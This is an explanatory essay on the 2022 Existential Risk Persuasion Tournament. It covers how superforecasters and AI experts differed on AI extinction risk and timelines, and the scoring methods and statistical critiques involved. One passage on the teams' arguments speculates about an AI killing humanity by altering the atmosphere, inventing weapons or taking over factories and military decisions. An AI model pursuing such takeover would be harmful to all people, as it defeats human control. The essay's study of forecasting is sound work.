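# AI timelines and extinction risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: the gaps between superforecasters and experts

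## The 2022 tournament: participants, questions and scoring

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate, and the rest were generalists with a record of accurate forecasting. They estimated the probability of disasters as far off as 2100, then spent months trying to persuade one another, mostly without success.

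*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the tournament's working paper, reported that AI divided superforecasters and experts more than any other threat. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Superforecasters also expected advanced AI to arrive later. The two disagreements seem connected, since someone who expects powerful AI only at the end of the century leaves little time for it to cause extinction before 2100. It is hard to tell how much of the difference in risk this explains, partly because of how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the participants, divided up the questions and paid for answers.

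### Why FRI ran the tournament

An ordinary forecasting tournament depends on scoring forecasts against outcomes. Participants assign probabilities to an election result or the price of gold, and within a year or two the organisers can see who forecast well and the forecasters can learn from their results. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed two ways to deal with forecasts that take decades to check. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose research made forecasting tournaments well known. The first proposal was to ask about early warning signs, events a few years away that are plausibly linked to the distant disaster. The second was to score people on how well they predict other people's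 forecasts, which can be checked within days. They called this kind of measure "intersubjective" and ranked it below scoring against real outcomes. They wrote that it deserved credence only where it could show statistical value, for example by reducing noise or by predicting things that can be checked. They also wanted forecasters to explain their reasoning, because a probability alone persuades hardly anyone, so they planned a "hybrid" tournament that would reward persuasion as well as accuracy.

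The XPT was the first large trial of these ideas. Karger gave its history in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He and Tetlock had applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. Covid had made people worry about pandemics, and the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*. Many people cited its table of estimates for each threat to humanity, though these were one person's guesses. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group that covered all these risks, and earlier estimates used such different definitions that nobody could compare them.

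### The participants

A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions. The term comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US government. The project picked out the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, and they typically stayed in the top 2% afterwards, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Luck alone would not explain that, but the record covers mostly politics and economics, over horizons of up to about two years. Nobody had tested whether the skill extends to AI, or to the year 2100.

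"Expert" was a vaguer label than "superforecaster", as Karger admitted to Rodriguez and Harris. FRI wrote to people in university laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. FRI wanted the number of experts in each field to match the number of questions on it, so AI, which had the most questions, got the most experts. The final sample consisted of 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 who studied existential risk in general. Below, "AI experts" means the 32 AI specialists, whom FRI's tables call "domain experts" on AI questions, and "all experts" means all 80.

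That leaves 89 superforecasters. One of FRI's early posts, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, reverses the two totals, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. This must be a mistake, because the expert counts by field add up to 80, and 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk.

Karger called the participants a convenience sample, made up of people willing to give four months to the subject. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats existential risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on such risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts therefore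 knew more about the subject, but many had probably chosen to work on it because it already worried them. Comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of that earlier worry. The AI experts' median is also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

### The questions

Everyone had to answer the questions about the risks themselves, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Two of them matter most here:

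- **AI catastrophe:** AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.
- **AI extinction:** AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000.

The risk gap is the difference between the two groups' median answers. Despite the tournament's name, these outcomes are narrower than Ord's definition of "existential risk", which includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent takeover of the world by machines that left nearly everyone alive would not count under either question.

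Participants also forecast the timing of AI progress. For the advanced AI question, they forecast the year in which a single AI system would first pass four listed tests. For the Bostrom question, they forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that is as capable as people in all areas. The timeline gap is the difference between the groups' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

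Sources differ on the number of questions. Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which relies on the XPT's forecasts of pandemics, gives 59. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the first results from 2025, gives 172. The larger figure most likely counts each date as a separate question, since many topics came with three dates and three times 59 is 177.

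Few participants could have answered every question well, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave each of them a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions and let them answer more if they wished. A few people answered every question, but some topics still received few forecasts. A reader commenting on FRI's July 2023 announcement of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If AI experts dropped out at the same rate as other experts, about 16 of the 32 finished, and only some of those 16 would have been assigned any particular shorter-run question. So few AI experts answered several of the questions about AI progress that FRI reported all experts together, as it did in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The "expert" forecasts on those questions may therefore include many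 answers from specialists in nuclear war or disease.

### The four stages

In the first stage each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.

In the second stage, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, while experts from every field were teamed together, so an AI specialist might be discussing AI largely with biologists and climate researchers. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.

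In the third stage, FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. This was the central stage of the experiment, because people who disagreed now had to argue with each other and had a financial incentive to do it well. In the fourth stage, teams saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own forecasts one last time. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

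The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and Karger put the total at more than five million words. Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They held their discussions in comment threads. One participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, recalled that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week.

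### Paying for accuracy

FRI could pay forecasters for accuracy on the short-run questions. It set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while reporting either 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

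Promising to pay forecasters in 2050 or 2100 would motivate no one, so for questions about those years FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will forecast. On each long-run risk question, participants gave three numbers: their own forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' forecast, and a prediction of the forecast by experts in that field. They were paid only for the two predictions of other people's forecasts.

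Suppose, for example, that the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 2% and the experts' median is 10%. Anna predicted medians of 3% and 8%, and Ben predicted 15% and 20%. If the penalty is the sum of the squared distances from the two medians, Anna's is 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005 and Ben's is 0.13² + 0.10² = 0.0269. Anna wins easily, and she would still win if her own forecast for the disaster were 40%.

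In their March 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues described how predicting other people's forecasts could lead forecasters toward the truth. Two teams of very accurate forecasters each predict the other's median, they cannot collude, and each assumes that the other is simply trying to get the answer right. A team's best guess about what careful, well-informed people will conclude is then whatever it concludes itself after careful thought. The result depends heavily on whose forecasts are being predicted. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if the task were to predict the answer of a random person in New York, the sensible prediction might be 50% whatever the facts.

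Karger described some experimental support for rewarding people who correctly predict superforecasters' answers. The study split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them questions whose answers would soon be known. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

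That is decent evidence for short-run questions but weaker support for the XPT, where the two groups held different views and spent weeks reading each other's arguments. A participant who had noticed that superforecasters tended to be sceptical about AI could predict a low number for them without believing it. A high reciprocal score in the tournament therefore mainly shows that someone understood the other participants. Those with higher scores also gave lower estimates of risk, but this does not establish that they were better at forecasting the year 2100.

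FRI mainly reports participants' personal forecasts, which are also the ones used to measure the risk gap. No money depended directly on their accuracy, so they are more like answers to an unusually long and thoughtful survey than bets, though participants did have to defend them in front of their teams.

### Paying for persuasion

FRI also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others' forecasts well. The March 2022 proposal had a formula for persuasiveness that was meant to reward educators and not demagogues. It subtracted each reader's Brier score (lower is better) after reading a rationale from their score before, then averaged the results over all readers. If a rationale moves someone from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.16 and the writer gains 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, the writer loses 0.20.

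The rule works only once the outcome is known. Nobody can yet say which direction was right on AI extinction by 2100, the question that divided the participants most, so the formula cannot yet separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones on that question.

### Why the results are medians

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summarises each group's forecasts by their median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. With small probabilities, the choice between median and mean can make a large difference. For example, forecasts of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 40% have a median of 0.5% but a mean of about 8.6%, almost entirely because of the 40% forecast. On the questions that had resolved by 2025, FRI found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation.

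The median hides the people at the extremes, who may have the most to say about a disaster. A confidence interval around the median measures how precisely the sample estimates the group's middle answer, so it can be narrow even if every member of the group is deeply uncertain.

Taking the median also doesn't correct for bias if the form of a question pushes everybody the same way. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when it asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. Example probabilities shown to respondents may account for part of that drop. An FRI employee, replying to comments on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities.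 That seems reasonable, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could matter when the forecasts in dispute are 0.38% and 3%. Karger acknowledged that most of what researchers know about eliciting forecasts comes from events with probabilities between 20% and 80%.

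## The forecasts at the close in October 2022

When forecasting closed, the median AI expert thought AI was about eight times as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 as the median superforecaster did. For AI catastrophe, the ratio was a little under six. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, gives these medians:

| Question | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
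|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In proportion the groups disagreed most about 2030, and in percentage points they disagreed most about 2100.

Almost any extinction would also be a catastrophe, so dividing one median by the other gives a rough idea of how often each group expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. For 2100 the answer is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. On that horizon, then, they disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all, and much less about whether it would go on to kill the rest. For 2050 the same division gives 4% and 22%, which is a real disagreement about the last step too. (A ratio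 of two medians need not match any one person's view, so these are only rough guides.)

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, nearly double their figure for AI. They thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, giving it a 0.38% chance, compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. For all causes combined, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%.

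Both groups still wanted more effort to go into reducing the threat from AI. FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, and both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only once, when FRI asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on prevention. Evidently a forecaster could put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1% and still think the world was neglecting the risk.

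### When advanced AI would arrive

Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the wording of the advanced AI question. Participants forecast when someone would train, test and make publicly known the first single AI system that meets all four of these tests:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which a human judge tries hard to tell the machine from a person.
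- It answers questions with high competency across diverse fields of expertise.
- It shows high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

A chatbot and a separate game-playing program would not count, because a single system has to do everything on the list. Nothing on the list concerns physical work, economic effects or danger, so a forecaster could expect such a system in 2030 and, without contradiction, think it would never hurt anyone.

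The Bostrom question has no such tests and turns on one philosopher's judgement.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Advanced AI: forecasters | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
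| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Bostrom question: forecasters | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

The 90% ranges reflect the forecasters' own uncertainty. Participants named the years by which they saw a 5% and a 95% chance of advanced AI, and each group's range runs between its median answers. The superforecasters' range easily includes the AI experts' median of 2046, and the AI experts' range includes the superforecasters' median of 2060. Most people in either group would not have been very surprised if the other group's date had proved right.

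On the Bostrom question, participants gave probabilities for fixed years, so there is no median year to compare. A straight line between the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 crosses 50% at about 2077 for superforecasters and about 2055 for AI experts. That would be a gap of about 22 years, compared with 14 on the advanced AI question. Both groups seem to have thought that getting Bostrom to agree would be harder than passing the four tests. In the follow-up survey, where FRI defined AGI by its effect on human labour, superforecasters expected it even later.

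These timeline forecasts come from very few AI experts. Five answered the Bostrom question. Even if they were a random draw from a larger population of AI experts, there would be a one in 16 chance that all five fell on the same side of that population's median, leaving it outside the range of their answers. Nine answered the advanced AI question, fewer than a third of the AI experts who forecast extinction, so most of the experts behind the risk gap did not contribute to the timeline gap.

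The figures for all experts are almost the same as those for AI experts except on Bostrom by 2030, which is somewhat reassuring. Some of that agreement is automatic, since "all experts" includes the AI experts. But at least 14 of the 23 or 24 experts who answered the advanced AI question specialised in something else, and adding them left the median at 2046. This counts against the idea that superforecasters expected AI later because they knew less about it. A specialist in pathogens or nuclear weapons has no obvious advantage over a superforecaster in predicting AI progress, though some of these experts studied existential risk in general and may have followed AI closely.

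The tournament experts' forecasts were not especially early by the standards of the time, either. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had two questions about AGI, one with easier criteria than the tournament's advanced AI question and one with harder criteria. On the day the tournament closed, the median forecasts were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. Both groups in the tournament expected advanced AI later than that.

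Hadshar also estimated the superforecasters' timelines indirectly, using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. The model starts from guesses, based partly on comparisons with biology, about how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, and projects when somebody could afford it. Superforecasters forecast several of the inputs, including the price of computation, spending on the largest training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. With their median forecasts for these inputs, the model gives about a 3% chance that the computation is affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs in 2020 gave 8%, 46% and 78%. Most of the difference came from superforecasters expecting slower falls in price and slower growth in spending after 2025.

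Those results are close to the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question for 2030 and 2050, which is some evidence that the question's odd wording did not cause their late dates. The evidence is weak because Hadshar kept Cotra's guesses about the computation required, which the superforecasters had never endorsed.

### The spread behind the medians

The 163 individual forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 ranged from zero to about 92%. Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters, and the smallest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion. Leaving out the zeros, the middle 90% of answers ran from roughly one in a million to 37%. The top of that range was several hundred thousand times the bottom, while the group medians differed by a factor of eight. One could therefore infer from a participant being a superforecaster that their forecast was probably low, but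 not much about how low.

A forecast of exactly zero is strange from a careful forecaster because, taken literally, it means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Some of the zeros may be rounded versions of tiny probabilities. There were also outliers in the other direction. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, while the group's median at the close was one in a million. Participants also recalled teammates who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Answers like these have little effect on a median unless there are many of them.

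They also discard information, and here the statistical critics had a point. Two anonymous reviewers assessed the working paper in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal publishes open reviews of research outside the journal system, and EconPapers, an index of economics papers, lists David Reinstein and Anca Hanea as joint authors of the summary with the two reviewers. The Unjournal later had the AI model Claude compare the working paper with the version published in a journal. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, quotes the summary's complaints, among them "Aggregation methods not appropriate", "CI not capturing the uncertainty properly" and "Dependence measures not estimated". ("CI" stands for confidence interval.)

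These verdicts come without reasons, but the pooled forecasts of AI extinction show why the method of aggregation matters. With the zeros removed and each forecast expressed as a yearly risk, the median is 0.0129% and the ordinary mean is 0.120%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* forecasts together and takes the *n*th root, is 0.0055%. The ordinary mean is about 22 times the geometric mean, so the choice between two respectable averages changes the answer more than the choice between superforecasters and AI experts. The geometric mean is also uninformative if any forecast is zero, because the result is then zero. FRI's choice of the median is defensible, but "the superforecasters' forecast" depends partly on that choice.

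The complaint about dependence could refer to several things, including one that matters for the risk gap: teammates read the same arguments. FRI calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new group of the same size from the actual forecasts, with repeats allowed, and taking its median. The simple version treats every forecast as independent. If forecasts within teams of 12 had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the group's average would be 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times what it would be with independent forecasts, and 88 superforecasters would provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. That would widen the intervals without necessarily closing the gap. *Deep Analysis* found that the journal version kept both the medians and the bootstrapped intervals, and that the reviews had received no written author response.

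Another way to narrow the spread is to give more weight to the people who best predicted others' forecasts. Hadshar reports separate medians for the top fifth of each group on reciprocal scoring. For AI extinction by 2100, the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had a median of 0.088% and the five AI experts had a median of 0.24%. For AI catastrophe, the medians were 1.82% and 3%. The top-scoring AI experts were closer to the superforecasters than to other AI experts.

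Hadshar thinks it plausible that the lower numbers are more accurate. But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think roughly as they do. An AI expert who privately believes in a 20% risk and guesses that superforecasters are at 5% will score badly, because the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A sceptical expert who makes the same assumption will guess close to that median. This would happen whether or not AI extinction is likely.

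### Selection

Many of the AI experts may have been worried about AI before they became experts, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The risk gap may therefore be a weaker reason to trust the AI experts than it would be if their worry came from knowing more about AI.

Meetups alone probably don't account for the whole gap. If the 42% figure holds for the 29 AI experts who forecast extinction, 12 of them had been to a meetup. If those 12 also gave the 12 highest forecasts, the median of the remaining 17 is the ninth-lowest forecast of the original 29. Leaving out the 12 then closes the gap only if at least nine of the 29 gave 0.38% or less. At least three did, because the top five reciprocal scorers had a median of 0.24%. Nine is possible, but closing the gap this way requires both an extreme pattern of attendance and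 a large sceptical minority among the AI experts.

Attendance is also a poor measure of bias, because some people go to such meetups after studying the arguments about AI and finding them convincing. But selection can work through much more than attendance. A four-month forecasting tournament is a natural extension of a superforecaster's existing hobby, but an odd use of an academic's time. The academics who agree to take part may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

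The experts' high dropout rate is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't prove it. The medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must include the last forecasts of people who left early. Including them is sensible, since the results would otherwise depend only on people who stayed to the end, but it means some "closing" forecasts were months old. The Unjournal's summary raised attrition as a possible source of bias, along with the question of whether the choice of experts was reasonable.

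AI Impacts tried much harder to avoid selection bias in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote individually to every author they could contact from a set of leading publication venues, concealed the topic in the invitation and paid people to respond. This design removes the most obvious way for worried people to become overrepresented, but it can't eliminate selection bias, because those who ignore the invitation may differ from those who answer.

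Three earlier surveys of AI researchers, from 2017 to 2019, gave median dates between 2060 and 2068 for human-level machine intelligence, later than the 2046 median that the tournament's AI experts gave for advanced AI. The gap might be due to how participants were selected, the rapid progress between those surveys and 2022, or the difference in targets, since human-level machine intelligence has to outperform people at every task.

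The published article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), has more direct evidence on whether worried participants were forecasting from knowledge. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The article interprets this as a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong.

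That may be right, but a coherent view of AI could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it is much more capable than people, and who expects that level of capability in the 2040s, has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Short-run accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because the Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between it and beliefs about existential risk.

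It is also unclear what knowledge is relevant, and neither group had expertise that covered the whole problem. An AI that tried to kill everyone would have to overcome governments, armies and people in remote places, and building language models does not make someone an expert on any of these. Superforecasters have the better record on geopolitics, but that record depends heavily on base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and there are no previous cases of a machine more capable than its makers.

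### Anchoring

FRI gave participants background material that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven are 5%, which is not far from the AI experts' median of 3%. People tend to give answers close to a number they have just seen, even when they have little reason to, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Perhaps the AI experts were reluctant to stray far from 5%, while superforecasters noticed that most of the estimates came from the same effective altruist circles and discounted them.

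Both groups saw the same list. If it pulled everyone towards 5%, it also raised the superforecasters' median and probably narrowed the gap. Anchoring could have created the gap only if AI experts were much more susceptible to it than superforecasters. The reverse seems at least as likely, because many experts already had a settled opinion about AI risk before they saw the list. Some had probably read the earlier estimates years before, though, and so would have been anchored before the tournament began.

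Anchoring may even have lowered some forecasts. One participant, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others were unwilling to go above the 10% estimate because they saw it as the most pessimistic position a reasonable person could hold.

The answer format is a more serious concern, since asking for odds instead of percentages cut the public's median estimate about 750,000-fold. If a switch to odds reduced both tournament groups' forecasts by the same factor, the AI experts' median would still be eight times the superforecasters'. But the superforecasters' answers might fall less if they are more used to handling small probabilities. Suppose the superforecasters' median fell a thousandfold and the AI experts' fell ten thousandfold, still a far smaller drop than the public's. The superforecasters' median would then be 0.00038%, higher than the AI experts' 0.0003%.

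Such large shifts are unlikely in people who spent months defending their numbers to teammates, but the example shows how much of the gap could depend on how people translate "very unlikely" into a number. This problem affects the timeline gap less, because participants answered the advanced AI question with years, and people have far more practice with dates than with probabilities below 1%.

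## Four months of discussion and how little changed

The participants wrote millions of words to one another, but at the end of October 2022 they were almost as divided as when they began. Karger et al. reported "minimal convergence" between the groups in the working paper and concluded in the journal article that neither side had materially changed the other's views. Lack of participation can't fully explain this, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

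### How the forecasts moved

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most of the others, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that AI experts and superforecasters came somewhat closer on AI risk during the persuasion stages, even though superforecasters grew more sceptical and so moved away from the experts. The AI experts must therefore have lowered their estimates by more than the superforecasters did. He described no clear pattern among specialists in existential risk in general.

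When two groups both lower their forecasts, the gap between them can shrink in percentage points while the ratio stays about the same. For example, if the AI experts had lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI from 4% to 3%, and the superforecasters had lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%, the gap would have narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The experts would still have thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

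McCluskey guessed that superforecasters were the more persuasive group because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities. By his count, 88 superforecasters gave forecasts on AI extinction, along with 27 AI experts and 44 other experts, and he thought this imbalance put mild peer pressure on the AI experts. An expert who commented on his account remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but agreed that the overall change was small. Both accounts could be accurate, because individual forecasts can move in opposite directions while the median barely changes.

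In the biggest shift McCluskey mentions, AI experts cut their forecast for the cost of computation in the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million, a 56-fold drop that brought them close to the superforecasters. He suspected that this meant something important but wasn't sure what. Very few AI experts answered questions of this kind. Only two answered a companion question about the amount of computation, compared with 33 superforecasters. The drop may therefore only reflect one or two people changing their minds or noticing a mistake. McCluskey kept his own forecast at $12 billion for 2030.

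Hadshar reports how the spread of timeline forecasts changed within each group, measured by the standard deviation. On the advanced AI question, the standard deviation fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts.

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so one person changing their forecast could produce a rise in standard deviation close to the reported 207%. If the five had put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and only the last had then gone up to 83%, the standard deviation would have risen by 206% while the median stayed at 46%. The 35% rise on the advanced AI question comes from nine people and isn't much more reliable.

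The falls in spread among superforecasters rest on about 30 people, so they are better evidence of a real change. But a narrower spread within one group doesn't bring it closer to the other group. If superforecasters' dates for advanced AI had a standard deviation of 20 years at the start, a 38% fall would reduce it to about 12. The AI experts' median date was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters', which would have been less than one standard deviation at the start and more than one at the end. A typical expert's date would therefore have become more unusual among superforecasters even if neither median had changed.

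In the second stage, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, so anyone with an extreme forecast had to defend it to people who mostly disagreed. If a few outliers move toward the group, the standard deviation can shrink considerably while the median barely changes. McCluskey worried that the scoring of long-run questions had also encouraged groupthink, though it rewarded people only for predicting the crowd's answer, whether or not they agreed with it.

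### What the teams argued about

Each team summarised its members' arguments in a written rationale, and Hadshar collected the main arguments. On timelines, people disagreed considerably about how much weight to give AI progress over the previous year or two. Those who expected advanced AI early pointed to new language models and image generators, and to Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform many kinds of task. Some believed that larger models and more data would be enough, without a theoretical breakthrough. Others deferred to people who had thought about the subject for years, such as Ajeya Cotra and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, or to Metaculus, whose median forecast on its easier AGI question had moved six years closer during 2022.

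Forecasters who expected AGI later pointed to about 75 years of AI research and the many optimistic predictions that had failed. They also cited Kurzweil, this time as someone whose bold claims hadn't come true. One team pointed out that nobody can tell during the steep part of an S-shaped curve when it will flatten. The team also compared AI with driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Other forecasters doubted that there would be training data for most human behaviour, or that spending on computation could keep growing so fast. Both sides mentioned war, which could halt research or start an arms race. One team raised the possibility that humanity lives in a simulation whose operators would block AGI.

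Some forecasters gave late dates for reasons that had little to do with AI's capabilities. A few thought developers might never bother to show that their best system could play *Montezuma's Revenge*, as the advanced AI question required. One gave "never" as the late end of their range because they saw a more than 5% chance that humanity would go extinct first. Such a forecaster would have had a late timeline partly because of a high estimate of risk, whereas high estimates of risk usually go with early timelines.

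The teams returned to timelines when they discussed extinction, and some treated doubt about when advanced AI would arrive as a reason for a low estimate of risk. Their rationales on AI catastrophe and AI extinction centred on whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time and whether it would have any plausible way to kill so many people. One team reasoned that only AGI could cause death on this scale, then cited experts who thought that current methods would never produce it. Another wrote, in nearly identical sentences on AI extinction and the Bostrom question, that not everyone expected better hardware, algorithms and models to be enough.

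It is less clear that such doubts separated the groups. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the risk from AI much higher than either group did, quotes the working paper's view that superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period of slower technical progress. The groups gave similar forecasts of AI scores in 2030 on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. They seem to have disagreed about whether high scores would indicate general intelligence or optimisation for narrow tasks. McCluskey, who read the dispute this way, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become.

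The other main argument, that killing everyone is extremely hard, applies no matter when AI arrives. The threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors, and one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, who don't depend on the rest of civilisation. Such people would pose no threat to an AI, so it would have little reason to hunt them down, just as it would have no reason to exterminate raccoons. Forecasters also expected armies to fight back while the AI was still trying to secure factories and chip supplies.

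Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI wouldn't need to hunt anyone. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and kill people as a side effect. It might also invent weapons that nobody had thought of. The sceptics' point about remote tribes is strong against a war of conquest but much weaker against a change to the whole planet's environment. However, the forecasters who raised such changes had to assume an AI with enormous physical power, which the sceptics doubted.

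The teams also disagreed about whether AI would have any motive to harm people and whether anyone would let it control dangerous systems. Some thought humans would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Others expected armies and companies to hand AI more and more decisions for the sake of speed. The teams were similarly split over whether an AI could improve itself too quickly for anyone to react.

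A forecast of extinction therefore combined several judgements, which alone made persuasion difficult. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying the chance that advanced AI arrives in time, the chance that it then turns against people or destroys what they need to live, and the chance that it kills nearly everybody. Doubling all three would raise the forecast to about 3%, the AI experts' figure. If an expert completely won the argument about timelines and the superforecaster doubled the first number, the forecast would rise only to 0.76%.

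### Why anyone expected agreement

The lack of movement is puzzling if one thinks of the participants as Bayesian reasoners. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing some piece of evidence, and revises it by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

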